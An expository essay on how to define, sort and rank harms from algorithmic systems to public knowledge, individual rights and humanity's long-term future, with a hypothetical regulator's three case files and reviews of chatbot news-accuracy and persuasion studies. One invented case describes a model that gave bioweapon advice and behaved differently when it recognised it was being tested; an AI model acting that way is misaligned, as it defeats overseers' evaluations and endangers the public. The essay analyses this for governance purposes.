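# Harms from algorithmic systems to public knowledge, individual rights and humanity's long-term future: how to sort, measure and rank them

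## What counts as a harm, and the three categories

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, predicts, decides or generates content, together with the organisation and the people using it. Examples include spam filters, programs that shortlist job applicants, social network feeds, and the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. Writers concerned about such systems worry about three different things: damage to what the public knows, violations of people's rights, and dangers to the long-term future of humanity. They disagree about which should come first. Much of that disagreement concerns values and evidence, but some arises because people use "harm" and "risk" in different senses without noticing.

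Including the people in the definition is a choice. The Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the European Convention on Human Rights, describes only the software. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) defines algorithmic systems as applications that perform tasks such as sorting, classifying and inferring data, recommending and deciding. But the same software can have very different effects depending on who uses it. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives the example of public officials who receive a program's output as mere advice. The officials are formally responsible for the decision, but when they have a large backlog, a thorough review only delays them, and they end up following the advice. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks,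 treats harms in general as the joint product of technical components and social conditions.

### Harm as a setback to interests

Most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm, according to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024). Most of the rest borrow their definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says a person has an interest, or stake, in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. An event harms her when it blocks or sets back one of those interests, leaving her worse off than she would have been without it.

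Some interests are in things nearly everyone needs, such as health and enough money; Feinberg calls these welfare interests. Others are in a person's own long-range goals, like raising a family or writing a book. Merely wanting something does not give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want his team to win, but a loss disappoints him without harming him. Many complaints about social media and chatbots concern irritation, offence or passing distress. Feinberg classes these separately as "hurts" and "offenses", which become harms only when they interfere with an interest. An insulting search result may only annoy someone, but a stream of insults that drives her off a platform she needs for her work harms her.

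The definition has known weaknesses. People can claim a stake in almost anything, and someone who has learned to expect little may not notice a setback that is obvious to everyone else. Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened also gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose a welfare agency's program wrongly halves a claimant's benefits on a day when a clerk would otherwise have wrongly stopped them altogether. She is better off than she would have been without the program, so the comparison implies that it did not harm her, which is hard to accept.

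Philosophers have proposed replacements, but these have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes Joseph Raz's proposal that to harm a person is to diminish his prospects, meaning his ability to choose among worthwhile options. This definition fits a loss of liberty well but fits pain alone badly, since pain can be dreadful without removing any of a person's options.

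The setback definition is probably good enough for classifying what algorithmic systems do, provided it also covers things that people hold in common. It needs to cover them because public knowledge has no single owner. Feinberg allowed for "pooled" interests, where several people gain or lose together. Smuha goes further and argues that society can have an interest beyond the sum of its members' interests. So in what follows, a harm is a setback to someone's interests or to a good that many people share.

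### Harms and wrongs

To wrong someone is to treat her unjustly, in a way that nobody could morally defend. Wrongs and harms are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but either can happen without the other.

Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a company that uses an automated system to decide on layoffs. The system selects an employee on good grounds. She loses her salary, which may be a serious setback, but nobody has treated her unjustly. Medicine has many such cases. A program that calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient contributes to physical damage every time it works as intended.

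A person can be wronged without being harmed. In an example adapted from the ethicist John Banja, a job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's hiring algorithm rejects him because he belongs to a legally protected group. Company B makes him an offer, which he gladly takes. He never liked Company A and would have turned it down anyway. Company A still wronged him, even though the rejection left him no worse off.

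The example works only if we let the job seeker decide what his own interests are. If everybody has an interest in fair treatment, then he did lose something, but every injustice also becomes a harm by definition. Feinberg thought that wrongs with no element of harm were rare, and a well-known hospital case suggests why. A commercial program that assigned extra care to patients used the cost of their care to estimate how ill they were, which biased it against Black patients. It wronged them, and for many it also meant less care. Diberardino and colleagues add that the program wronged the white patients too, although they benefited, because their treatment was also unjust. That is more debatable, since it is at least odd to call people victims of an injustice that benefits them.

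Feinberg used "harm" in two senses. In his theory of what the state may punish, he counted only setbacks that come from wrongful conduct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In that sense, a professional who loses a tennis match has not been harmed, nor has a firm that fails because a rival makes a better product. Smuha adopts this narrower sense, and Diberardino and colleagues criticise her for conflating the two ideas. This seems a little harsh, since Feinberg did the same when he wrote about criminal law. But the criticism has force when the aim is to rank harms, because counting only wrongful setbacks would leave out justified layoffs, however many there were.

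The wide sense is therefore more useful here, because it counts a setback whether or not anybody acted unjustly. A violation of a right also counts, as a rights-based harm, even if it left the person no worse off. This is an addition to the setback definition, but the European Union's AI Act similarly includes violations of rights. Its definition of a "serious incident", given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, alongside death and serious harm to health. Nobody has to show a loss for such a breach to count.

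The distinction between a harm and a wrong matters mostly because it affects who owes what to whom. A storm and an assault can break the same bone, but only the assault gives the victim a complaint against somebody. Telling whether there is such a complaint often requires knowing the circumstances. A cook who accidentally cuts her finger has normally been harmed but not wronged. If her employer runs a dangerously unsafe kitchen, she has probably been wronged as well. Similarly, the output of a hiring program is rarely enough to show whether an applicant was wronged.

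### Risk and existential risk

A risk is a possible harm, described by its probability and its severity. The AI Act uses the same two ingredients.

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that industry and academics regularly confuse risks with harms that have already happened. For example, they cite a Microsoft classification that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something fails. They also suspect that companies like to talk about risk because it draws attention away from damage already done. Their paper is an opinion piece and cannot establish that motive, but their complaint about terminology is fair.

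Bias and extinction can each be called a harm or a risk, depending on whether they have happened or only might happen. Discrimination by a hiring program last year was a harm, and the possibility that the program will discriminate next year is a risk. Researchers can study discrimination through complaints, court cases and measurements. The long-term future of humanity is unusual only because its worst outcomes have never occurred, so there are no past cases to count.

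In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) treats probability in such cases, where it cannot be a frequency, as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. He illustrates this with a cave that may have a hungry lion in it. If you can't tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for your decision, even if it is empty.

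Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from one person, through a region and the whole world, up to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is at the top of both scales. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* uses a simpler version of these scales, in which a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a lifetime prison sentence is personal and terminal. A program that helped to put an innocent man in prison for life would therefore be at the top of the severity scale. His case differs from an existential catastrophe in how many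 people it affects and for how long.

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive but stagnate permanently, reach great technological power in an irreparably bad form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Extinction counts only if it is premature because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe.

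Bostrom's use of "humanity" is odd because he does not mean *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed so much that biologists would call them another species, he thinks that need not be a catastrophe and might be a very good thing. Someone who cares about the human species in particular will count different outcomes as catastrophes.

### The three categories

**Harm to public knowledge**, also called epistemic harm, damages people's ability to form true beliefs and to know whom to trust, which is a shared good. Smuha's example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters and send them political messages to match. The messages may have manipulated the voters who received them. They also harmed people who had never had a Facebook account, because those people were taking part in a public debate where they could not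 see what others had heard. Smuha files the case under harm to democracy, a broader category that includes harm to public knowledge. The Council of Europe makes the general point, in a separate text on its guidelines, that a system may do collective damage to the population at large without adversely affecting any individual's human rights.

**Rights-based harm** denies an identifiable person something they are entitled to, such as equal treatment, privacy, liberty or a fair hearing. For example, if a facial recognition system that works worse on dark skin leads the police to stop an innocent Black man, he has been denied equal treatment. In principle he can complain to a court, but he may never learn that software was involved.

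**Long-run risk to humanity** is risk to the species' survival, self-government or future development. One example is a worldwide regime that uses AI systems to run its censorship, policing and weapons so well that no later generation can remove it. This would be a disaster even if nobody died, and most of its victims would be born after it began. If the regime were permanent and crippling, it would be an existential catastrophe. The category also includes the danger of a regime that fell after two centuries, which would not be an existential catastrophe.

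These three categories are a simplification, and few published classification schemes use exactly the same ones. Shelby and colleagues, for instance, have five main types, and Smuha has individual, collective and societal harm. The three categories also leave out some harms. The justified layoff is a harm, but it damages neither public knowledge nor anyone's rights, and it hardly threatens the species. Much the same is true of the electricity that data centres use. Public knowledge is also not the only good that people share. Smuha argues that everyone, including those the faulty cameras never misjudge, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Omissions like these matter because, as Shelby and colleagues warn, a classification directs people's attention to some issues and away from others.

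### Why rank them at all

Harms have to be ranked because money, staff and legislative time are limited. This is true even though the Council of Europe's recommendation calls human rights "indivisible", and ranking will be little comfort to a person whose rights a system has violated but whose case did not come first. The recommendation also urges governments to give their oversight bodies the resources to investigate, but however much they give, time spent on one case is not available for another. Bostrom makes a similar point about charity, arguing that altruism is too scarce to use on whatever feels good.

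An agency that refuses to rank harms still ends up ranking them. If it handles complaints in the order they arrive, it ranks them by date and puts any harm that nobody complains about last. Existing law ranks harms too. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator, sums up the Act's approach as stricter rules for higher risks, with few or no rules for systems such as spam filters and computer games. Any such ranking can leave something out. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, the trade adviser Heidi Lund argues that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and so miss the effects on society that build up gradually from lawful systems.

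Anyone who draws up a ranking, or has to judge somebody else's, needs answers to these questions:

- Which category does a particular harm belong to, and what if it belongs to more than one?
- What evidence would show that a system has damaged public knowledge, and not merely carried some false statements?
- How can one establish that a system violated a person's rights, especially when that person never found out?
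- What do estimates of the risk to humanity's long-term future rest on, and how far can anyone trust them?
- Can a single severity scale hold a wrongful arrest, a misled electorate and the end of the species?
- Which rule should decide what comes first? Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, leads to one answer, and there are several others.
- Does attention to one category come at the expense of the others, or does a harm in one make harms in another more likely?
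- What happens to a ranking once legislators try to write it into law?

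## Sorting a harm into a category

Three questions are enough to sort most harms: what does the harm damage, who bears it, and how soon, how certain and how extreme is it? Only the first answer decides the category. The others describe the harm and matter for ranking it.

An invented example will help. Suppose a national regulator can investigate any algorithmic system in its country, and it has three open files.

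- File A is about a chatbot that answers voters' questions. Two million people use it in the weeks before an election. A newspaper has found that it sometimes gives the wrong deadline for postal votes and sometimes misdescribes what a party proposes.
- File B is about a benefit-fraud score. A welfare agency's program scores every claimant on how likely he or she is to be cheating. The agency stops payments to people with high scores while it investigates them, and it never tells them about the score. Immigrants get high scores more often than other claimants in the same circumstances.
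- File C is about a highly capable general-purpose model, which its developer plans to release next month. Nobody has complained about it, because nobody outside the company has used it. In the developer's own tests, the model gave useful advice on making biological weapons, and it sometimes behaved differently when it recognised that it was in a test.

### What the harm damages

File A belongs mainly under harm to public knowledge. Voters rely on the chatbot to find out how the election works and what the parties want, and some of them now have false beliefs about both. The regulator should also list the file under harm to individual rights. A voter who posts her ballot late because the chatbot gave her the wrong date loses a vote she was entitled to cast. The company may have violated her right or only made a mistake that prevented her from using it, depending on what it owed her. The regulator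 can record a possible violation without deciding whether one occurred.

File B is mainly a rights case. Claimants are entitled to equal treatment, and to a chance to answer an accusation before they lose their income. The score may also damage public knowledge. Suppose immigrants make up a tenth of claimants and cheat exactly as often as everyone else. If half of the people the agency investigates are immigrants, then immigrants will account for about half of the fraud it finds. The agency's published figures will be correct, but readers may well conclude from them that immigrants are nine times as likely to cheat.

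File C belongs mainly under long-run risk to humanity. One worry is that somebody could use the model to start a pandemic. Another is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

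The same model could also do more familiar damage. Somebody could use it to make sexual images of a real person without her consent, which violates her privacy. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. If the company in file A rebuilds its chatbot on the new model, files A and C will concern the same software. The regulator should therefore sort harms rather than systems, and let one file hold entries in several categories.

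### Who bears it

All three of Smuha's types of harm, individual, collective and societal, can occur in file B. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefits suffers an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to all the claimants who are scored wrongly, who may not know each other. The societal harm is to the rule of law, because the legal rules are now built into a program, and officials often can't see its data or the choices made in designing it. Even people who will never claim a benefit have a stake in whether officials can answer for their decisions.

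These types can't be matched to the three categories by treating rights-based harms as individual and harms to public knowledge as societal. The damage to the rule of law in file B falls on society but has little to do with what the public knows. Long-run risk fits badly too, because most of the people who would bear it do not exist yet. Smuha mentions future generations when she compares AI with pollution, but she gives them no type of their own. Asking who bears a harm helps evaluators notice harms that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it is a poor way to choose a category for them.

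### How soon, how certain and how extreme

Researchers often split the problems of AI into near-term ones, such as bias and privacy, and long-term ones, such as machines far more intelligent than people. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this split runs together four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's systems or from much more advanced ones?
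- Impacts: do the effects come soon or much further in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large is the damage?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and writers often use one of them to define "near-term" and a different one to define "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Miles Brundage's guide to working in AI policy. He defines near-term issues by timing, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise, or get much worse, when AI is far more advanced. Some harms then don't clearly fit either category. If today's hiring and welfare programs entrench inequality in a way that later generations can't reverse, a current technology has a very long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect such cases.

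The split also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument, which Etzioni was attacking, does not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and whether such work could achieve anything, which a survey about dates could not settle.

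People grouped under the label "near-term" may work on today's harms for different reasons, which the label doesn't show. Someone may think we owe more to people who are already alive, that advanced AI is too hard to predict, or that today's harms are as serious as anything to come. Rapid progress in AI might change her mind if she had thought it too hard to predict, but not if she thinks we owe more to the living.

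Categories based on capability also go out of date. A model that could pass medical licensing exams would have counted as quite advanced in 2020, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now pass them.

None of the four dimensions should decide the category. The "long-run" in long-run risk to humanity refers to what is at stake, not when the harm happens. A catastrophe that ended humanity next year would belong in that category, while a pension program that first discriminated against someone in 2060 would cause rights-based harm. The regulator should still record all four dimensions, because they will affect the ranking. File B involves a simple program, effects that claimants feel within days, and good evidence. File C involves new capabilities and far higher stakes, but the harm has no date and the evidence is much weaker.

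Harms in one of these two categories are more certain, while those in the other are more extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be central to the division among researchers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot there, so he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that prioritised risks from advanced AI, said that, other things equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. They disagreed about what to do first, though neither had put a harm in the wrong category.

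### What the published schemes separate

The regulator can start from the dozens of classifications researchers have published. Four of the main ones differ mostly in what they sort by.

Shelby and colleagues sort harms by kind into five themes: representational harms, such as stereotyping; allocative harms, where a system withholds jobs, loans or benefits; quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups; interpersonal harms, such as stalking and loss of privacy; and harms to society. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them twice, by cause and by outcome. The outcomes fall into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 86 papers and covers only threats to whole societies or economies, in 13 categories. Bengio and colleagues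 sort by mechanism into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, by which they mean risks from the widespread use of AI.

The three categories end up in different places in each scheme:

| Scheme | Harm to public knowledge | Rights-based harm | Long-run risk to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | "Information harms", within harms to society | Mostly allocative, quality-of-service and interpersonal harms; wrongful arrest is within harms to society | No place |
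| Slattery and colleagues | Mainly the misinformation domain | Mainly the discrimination and privacy domains | Parts of the misuse and AI safety domains |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Information; part of democracy | Discrimination and fundamental rights, at large scale only | Control, warfare, irreversible change and power, in their worst forms |
| Bengio and colleagues | Spread over all three headings | Mostly outside the scope, apart from crimes such as fraud and sexual deepfakes | Loss of control; the worst uses of biological and chemical weapons |

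The scheme of Shelby and colleagues is probably the most useful of the four for file B, because it separates harms that the rights category groups together. A program that wrongly refuses benefits does allocative harm. A speech recogniser does quality-of-service harm if it gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as one study they cite found. But the scheme has no category for extinction, the worst outcome in file C, because of how Shelby and colleagues built it. They searched computing research for phrases like "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", and they defined harms as adverse lived experiences, which leaves out extinction because nobody has lived through one. Their paper does use the phrase "existential harm", but to mean portraying people in overly reductive terms.

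Bengio and colleagues have nearly the opposite gap. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright. The 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so a case like file B hardly appears. They say this openly, and add that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, so their table of contents is not a list of priorities.

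Sorting by mechanism also splits harm to public knowledge across several categories. Deliberate manipulation counts as malicious use, fabricated answers as malfunctions, and the declining quality of information as a systemic risk. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent each of them, but a wrong voting deadline misleads people just as much whether a hacker planted it or the model made it up.

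The word "systemic" is easy to misread because legal categories need not match those used elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* follows the EU's AI Act, which uses the word for large-scale risks from highly capable general-purpose models. If a lone terrorist used the model in file C to make a weapon, Bengio and colleagues would file this under malicious use, while the Act's definition could make it a systemic risk. "Privacy" is also ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues point out that it can refer to a model leaking personal data or to freedom from government surveillance.

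*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* leaves out small harms by design. It would include nationwide discrimination but not one claimant's loss of benefits. It also includes harms to animals and to AI systems that might be capable of suffering, which few other schemes mention. The paper is a rapid literature review and does not assess whether any of the risks is plausible.

The Repository is the broadest of the four. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered only eight of their 24 subdomains and the most complete covered 20, so a regulator that adopts a single framework will probably miss something. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders using the Repository would sort the same risk in the same way. It also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, although an expert survey built on it addresses this.

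### Where the Repository's 24 subdomains belong

Slattery and colleagues did not design their subdomains around public knowledge, rights and the long-run future, so sorting them into these categories takes judgement, and other people would place some of them differently. The placement below depends on what each described harm damages.

| Placement | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Harm to public knowledge | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
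| Rights-based harm | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups; compromise of privacy; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Long-run risk to humanity | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals |
| More than one category | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; loss of human agency and autonomy; power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
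| A harm, but in none of the three | Exposure to toxic content; overreliance and unsafe use; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm; AI welfare and rights |
| Mainly a cause of harm | Security vulnerabilities; competitive dynamics; governance failure; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |

Only eight of the 24 subdomains fit a single category, and some of those fit loosely. Most cyberattacks, for instance, do not threaten humanity and are under long-run risk only because their subdomain also includes weapons that might.

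Environmental harm shows why it isn't enough to ask who bears a harm. Smuha uses pollution as her model for societal harm because it builds up gradually and damages something everyone shares. But pollution doesn't damage knowledge, and it would become a long-run risk only if it threatened humanity's future. The regulator therefore needs an extra heading for recording harms like this.

Loss of human agency falls into different categories depending on its scale. If a program makes a decision that someone was entitled to have a say in, that person suffers a rights-based harm, but if many people stop checking what machines tell them, the harm is to public knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. This is a single study, and the immediate risk is to patients, but some researchers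 argue that weaker decision-making skills could also leave people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors. If that happened everywhere, it would threaten humanity's ability to govern itself, though Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative.

Power centralization is even harder to categorize, because power is not a harm until somebody uses it. A firm that dominates the AI market might overcharge its customers, which fits none of the three categories. If it also owns the chatbots that most people consult, it could damage public knowledge. A government that uses AI to find and jail its opponents violates their rights, and if it uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, it becomes a long-run risk. So the regulator has to ask what the powerful are doing and whether anyone could still stop them.

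### How sorting goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to list a cause as a harm. A lack of transparency, for example, hurts nobody until somebody needs an explanation and can't get one. In file B the harm is that claimants cannot challenge the score, and the program's opacity is one reason why. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* helps prevent this mistake by listing its 13 kinds of risk separately from 50 sources of risk, such as automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and races between developers. Even so, its list of risks includes failures of governance, which matter mostly because of the harms they cause.

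A regulator that sorts harms by cause will put very different harms in the same category. For example, a race between developers could lead to a leak of medical records or to a catastrophe. Causes can also be hard to identify. When Slattery and colleagues sorted risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, they put about a fifth under "other", because the source was unclear or the risk came from the two interacting. The regulator should still record causes, in a separate column, because they help to show who could prevent the harm.

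A harm that fits two categories can also easily be counted twice. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both the Repository's misinformation domain and its domain for malicious use. Slattery and colleagues put each such risk in whichever subdomain seemed most relevant, which prevents double counting but hides the fact that the risk also fits another. Their total of 1,725 counts entries in documents, and different documents often describe the same risk, so it is not a count of distinct risks. A domain with many entries is one that people write about a lot, whether or not it does much damage.

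If 400 claimants in file B wrongly lose their benefits, the collective harm consists of those 400 losses, so the regulator must not count it again. The damage to the rule of law gets its own entry because it is damage to something other than the claimants' benefits. When it is unclear whether two entries describe the same harm, it helps to imagine repairing one and check whether the other remains. If the agency repaid every claimant tomorrow, they would still have had no chance to answer the accusation, so the lost money and the missing hearing are separate harms. In file A, by contrast, a voter's missed deadline might appear once as "misinformation" and again as "overreliance". If the election office accepted her late ballot, that would repair the harm in both entries, so her lost vote should count once.

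Finally, a harm can go unrecorded because it is small for each person. Smuha identifies several reasons why nobody complains. People may not know that a system has harmed them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem, or they may find the harm too minor to be worth challenging, which is the threshold problem. They may also have consented to the practice for some personal gain, even though it affects people who never consented. And when a societal harm comes from the repeated acts of many organisations, no single act may look bad enough to investigate.

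If the chatbot's errors about party programmes in File A change the vote of one user in 200, then two million users would produce 10,000 changed votes, and fewer than that can decide a close election. Hardly anyone would notice, and the people who changed their votes might be content with their choice. If the regulator opens files only when a victim comes forward, it may never open this one.

Small percentages can mislead in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues cite company data suggesting that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people, but a regulator that recorded only the percentage would probably not look into it. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, and Bengio and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular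 mental health problem.

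## Testing whether a system harms public knowledge

An algorithmic system can damage public knowledge in at least four ways. It can give people false answers, talk them into opinions on bad grounds, choose what they see so that they end up knowing less, or slowly take away the readers, income and practice that independent sources and experts need. These harms threaten what Elizabeth Seger and other researchers call "epistemic security", a society's ability to produce, spread and check reliable information even when somebody tries to disrupt it.

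The ideal test for all four compares what people know, and whom they trust, with what they would have known and trusted without the system. Hardly any study manages this. Researchers usually measure something related, such as the error rate of a chatbot's answers, people's opinions about policy, or how warmly people feel towards the other political party. Anyone judging the evidence has to work out how well that measurement reflects the harm.

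### False answers

To test file A, the voters' chatbot, the regulator first needs a set of real questions from voters, in their own words, and a count of how many the chatbot gets wrong. It also needs a comparison, so it could give half of a random sample of voters the chatbot and the other half an ordinary search engine, then a few days later quiz everyone about the postal deadline. If the chatbot's users did worse, the chatbot harmed their knowledge. A chatbot with a 5% error rate could still pass this test, because the websites people used before might have been wrong more often, or people might not have looked anything up at all.

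Published audits count problems but don't compare them with a baseline. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on audience searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them and found at least one significant problem in 45%.

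The 45% figure covers several kinds of problem, so it doesn't mean that 45% of answers were false. The most common problem was sourcing, in 31% of answers, where the assistant might cite a page that didn't support its claim or give no source at all. Significant errors of fact or quotation, the kind that could materially mislead a reader, appeared in 20%. Someone who reads a true sentence with the wrong link beside it hasn't acquired a false belief, but will find the claim harder to check and may credit the wrong outlet. The 20% is therefore the better figure for false belief, while the 31% bears more on whether people can tell whom to trust.

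Sourcing also explains most of the gap between the assistants. Gemini's answers had significant problems 76% of the time, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, and 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems. Problems other than sourcing varied by topic. The journalists flagged them in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

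The graders worked for broadcasters whose articles the assistants were summarising, and those broadcasters are campaigning for AI companies to treat their work better. That doesn't make the grades wrong. However, nobody graded human-written news by the same criteria, so the audit can't show whether readers would have done better elsewhere. The products also change quickly. Among the answers the BBC graded itself, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round, which the BBC ran, to 37% in this one.

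By February 2026 chatbots were doing much better on a narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks. Each question was about a particular fact, such as a date or a place, in that day's BBC stories. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69%. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy dropped by 16–17% on average.

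The chatbots did worst on questions that contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered some facts in their questions, as a person who half remembers a story might, and accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. This matters a great deal for file A, because a voter who asks where to post her ballot on Friday, when the deadline is Thursday, needs the chatbot to correct her. A regulator who tests only questions without mistakes won't find out whether it does.

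Accuracy also varied by language, from 79% in Hindi to between 89% and 91% for the other five regional services. The chatbots understood Hindi, but they tended to answer from English pages and cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. This may be a case of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone in her capacity as a knower, for instance by giving her word too little credit because of who she is. Local reporters covered the story first-hand, but the chatbots relied on an English page about it. It is debatable whether this is an injustice or just poor engineering. If it is an injustice, it belongs in two categories, because the same fault leaves Hindi speakers worse informed and wrongs the journalists.

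The test was favourable because search tools find BBC pages easily. It also slightly favoured Gemini 3 Flash, which both wrote and answered the questions.

Neither audit checked what readers believed afterwards, but surveys give a rough idea of how much people trust these answers. The EBU reports that just over a third of British adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. American users seem warier. Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly half of the people who get news from chatbots said they had seen information there that they thought was inaccurate, and about a third said they found it hard to tell what was true.

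### Persuasion

A persuasive system damages public knowledge when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with more confidence than the evidence supports. But a chatbot that convinces a smoker to quit by giving him accurate statistics has improved what he knows. So a good study would test what people believe about the facts after the conversation, as well as which side they are on.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

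The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Personal information about users made chatbots less than half a point more persuasive on average, though many people fear that chatbots will exploit it. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked much better. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across all the set-ups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

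The models that made the most claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A nine-minute conversation therefore included nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

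The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the rest of the data, too, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a campaign can be honest and lose little persuasive power, but a developer who trains a model only to persuade may spread many false claims without intending to.

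Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections. In one, described in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. They exceeded ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it.

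The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, though, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, giving all chatbots the same instruction to be truthful will not make them equally accurate.

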